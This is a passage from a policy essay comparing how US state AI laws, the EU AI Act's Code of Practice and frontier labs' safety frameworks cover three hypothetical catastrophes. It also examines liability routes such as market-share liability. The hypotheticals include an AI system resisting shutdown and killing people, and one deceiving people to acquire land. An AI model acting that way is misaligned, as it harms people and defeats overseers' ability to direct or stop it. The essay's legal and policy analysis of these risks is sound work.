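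The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, would start the audits in 2028. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company to check whether the developer had met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own plan. An audit could therefore reveal that a laboratory had failed to test whether its system would resist shutdown after promising to do so. But the auditor would have no reason to ask about land or food if the plan didn't mention them.

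All three states' laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government. If the United States fought in a war between drone fleets, like the one in Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, its fleet would probably be exempt.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way for providers of general-purpose models to comply with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* takes three essential features of systemic risk from the Act. The risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

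According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks themselves.

The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers case A, and also case B if people can't switch the system off once they notice the danger. Unlike the American definition, it doesn't depend on a crime or a single incident, so it makes no difference whether the system steals the land or buys it.

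The Code also lists model tendencies that could create systemic risk. One is "lawlessness", which includes acting without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of the people the model affects. This is close to a definition of indifference, and it would apply to case B whether or not the system intended anyone to die.

It is unclear whether slow economic harm is covered. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, mentions negative effects on economic security. The Code lists economic security, the environment and concentration of power as examples for providers to draw on when they look for further risks, and it includes collusion, conflict and other interactions between AI systems among the possible sources of risk. Under the Code, speed contributes to systemic risk but isn't essential. A famine that took ten years could therefore qualify, especially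 as being hard to reverse also counts towards systemic risk.

Case C still has two problems. First, the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but by the time machine firms are outbidding people for farmland, the bidding software may be quite ordinary. Second, each provider assesses only the risks from its own model. If a dozen companies each supplied a twelfth of the software, each could truthfully report that people would starve whether or not it withdrew its model.

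The Act's drafters may have had disasters smaller than extinction in mind, because the largest chain reaction the recital mentions would affect a whole city, community or field of activity.

### What companies have promised

The state laws require large developers to follow their own published plans, so the choice of risks in those plans has some legal force. Anthropic's is the Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced the current structure, describes three thresholds that trigger duties whatever Anthropic's competitors do:

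- Chemical and biological weapons: Anthropic keeps up a defined level of protection, including filters, limits on access and security controls.
- High-stakes sabotage: it describes in detail what its models can do and how it monitors them.
- Automated research and development: it pursues the relevant goals in a public list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap.

Case A is close to an extreme form of sabotage. Case B might also count as sabotage if the system deceived people to get its land, but a system that built openly and ignored the consequences is harder to classify. None of the three thresholds covers harm that many systems cause together, although automated research could bring case C closer by speeding up automation in general.

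The policy also provides for outside review. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, which they revise from time to time. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set duties for capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Among other conditions, a capability had to pose a risk of harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slowly developing famine that a new law could still prevent would be unlikely to meet this condition until very late.

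The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also covered models that might use their reasoning to evade human control, which brings it closer to case A than OpenAI's three areas. Neither company had a category for harm from many systems that each worked as their owners wanted.

| Text | Case A | Case B | Case C |
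|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York (final version) and Illinois | Covered | Covered if the system evades control or commits a listed crime, otherwise unclear | Omitted |
| New York (original bill, never in force) | Covered | Covered if a human would be guilty of a crime such as manslaughter | Omitted |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Covered | Covered if people can't stop the system | Unclear |
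| Anthropic (thresholds in version 3.0) | Covered as sabotage | Unclear | Omitted |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Partly covered, through weapons and self-improvement | Unclear | Omitted |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Covered | Unclear | Omitted |

### Why the line is there

Legislators explained some of their choices in the opening findings of SB 53. They wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. They left out systemic risks, the class in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that would probably contain case C.

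The findings also call for "targeted interventions" that balance the benefits of AI against its risks, and say the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They add that these companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that new legislation may then be necessary. In New York, a State Senate document presents the original bill as protection against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm". According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the sponsor of Illinois's SB 315 wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

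The single-incident requirement may be there to make reporting practical. An incident report has to give a date, and in California the developer has to file it within 15 days of discovering the incident. A market famine has no obvious date, and no developer would know it was responsible for reporting it.

Critics have mostly complained that the laws are vague about the dangers they do cover. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise thinks policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term.

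The vagueness could matter for case C, because some researchers use "loss of control" very broadly. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) count everything from an AI system that quickly copies itself out of a laboratory to gradual disempowerment as loss of control. The American laws would be hard to read that way, since they refer to loss of control of "a frontier model", and in case C every model still obeys its owner. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that most existing frameworks focus on the misalignment of individual models.

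California plans to review SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by January 2027, but the law doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk" in that review. New York's new AI office can recommend any change to the state's law in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

### Suing one laboratory

The New York and Illinois laws penalise companies for failing to publish, report or follow their plans, but don't give victims a right to sue. They leave other law in place, so victims would have to rely on ordinary liability rules.

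In case A, these rules at least identify someone to pursue. No court can convict the AI system, because criminal law applies to persons and the system isn't one. The system's intention doesn't pass to the laboratory either, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the managers themselves had a guilty state of mind, for instance by showing that they knew the system might kill people and ignored the danger.

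A civil claim for negligence requires less. The families would have to show that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the deaths, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. None of this depends on the system's goals, so the law of negligence treats cases A and B much alike. The laboratory in case B might have a better defence, because famine is harder to foresee when a machine is asked to find electricity than violence is when a machine is allowed to control its own off switch.

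A developer might also blame someone else. New York's original bill limited a developer's responsibility for harm by an intervening human, such as a terrorist who misused a model. It would have held the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. This rule didn't cover acts of the AI system itself, so it would not have protected the laboratory in case A. The final law has no such rule, but large developers can still argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. In case C, each developer would have a good argument that the others were responsible.

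### Suing ten thousand firms

Courts have occasionally found ways to deal with harm when nobody can say which company caused it. The best-known American example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years Judith Sindell could not tell which one had made the pills her mother took.

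The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with 10 per cent of the market would pay $100,000 of a $1 million judgment.

Part of this carries over to case C. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each own 0.01 per cent of the world's farmland. Land registers would show each firm's share, and hectares of farmland are roughly interchangeable, as the pills were. Each firm would owe only $100 of a $1 million judgment, but if a million people won such judgments, it would owe $100 million, which could be a serious deterrent.

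The main difference is that each drug company's pills could cause cancer even if no other company had made any. In case C, each purchase is lawful and does no harm on its own. A court would have to decide that buying farmland becomes wrongful once other firms have bought too much of it, although the buyer may have no way of knowing when that has happened. Legislators could set a limit in advance, but judges would probably be reluctant to invent one. Courts have seldom extended market-share liability far beyond DES, even for clearly dangerous products.

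Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so the threat of damages can help only if companies fear being liable for smaller, earlier disasters. Cases A and B might produce such disasters. For example, a system that resists shutdown could injure a few people before it was able to kill everyone, and their claims might force its developer to change course. In case C, the early signs would be lower wages and higher rents, and courts don't normally award damages for either.
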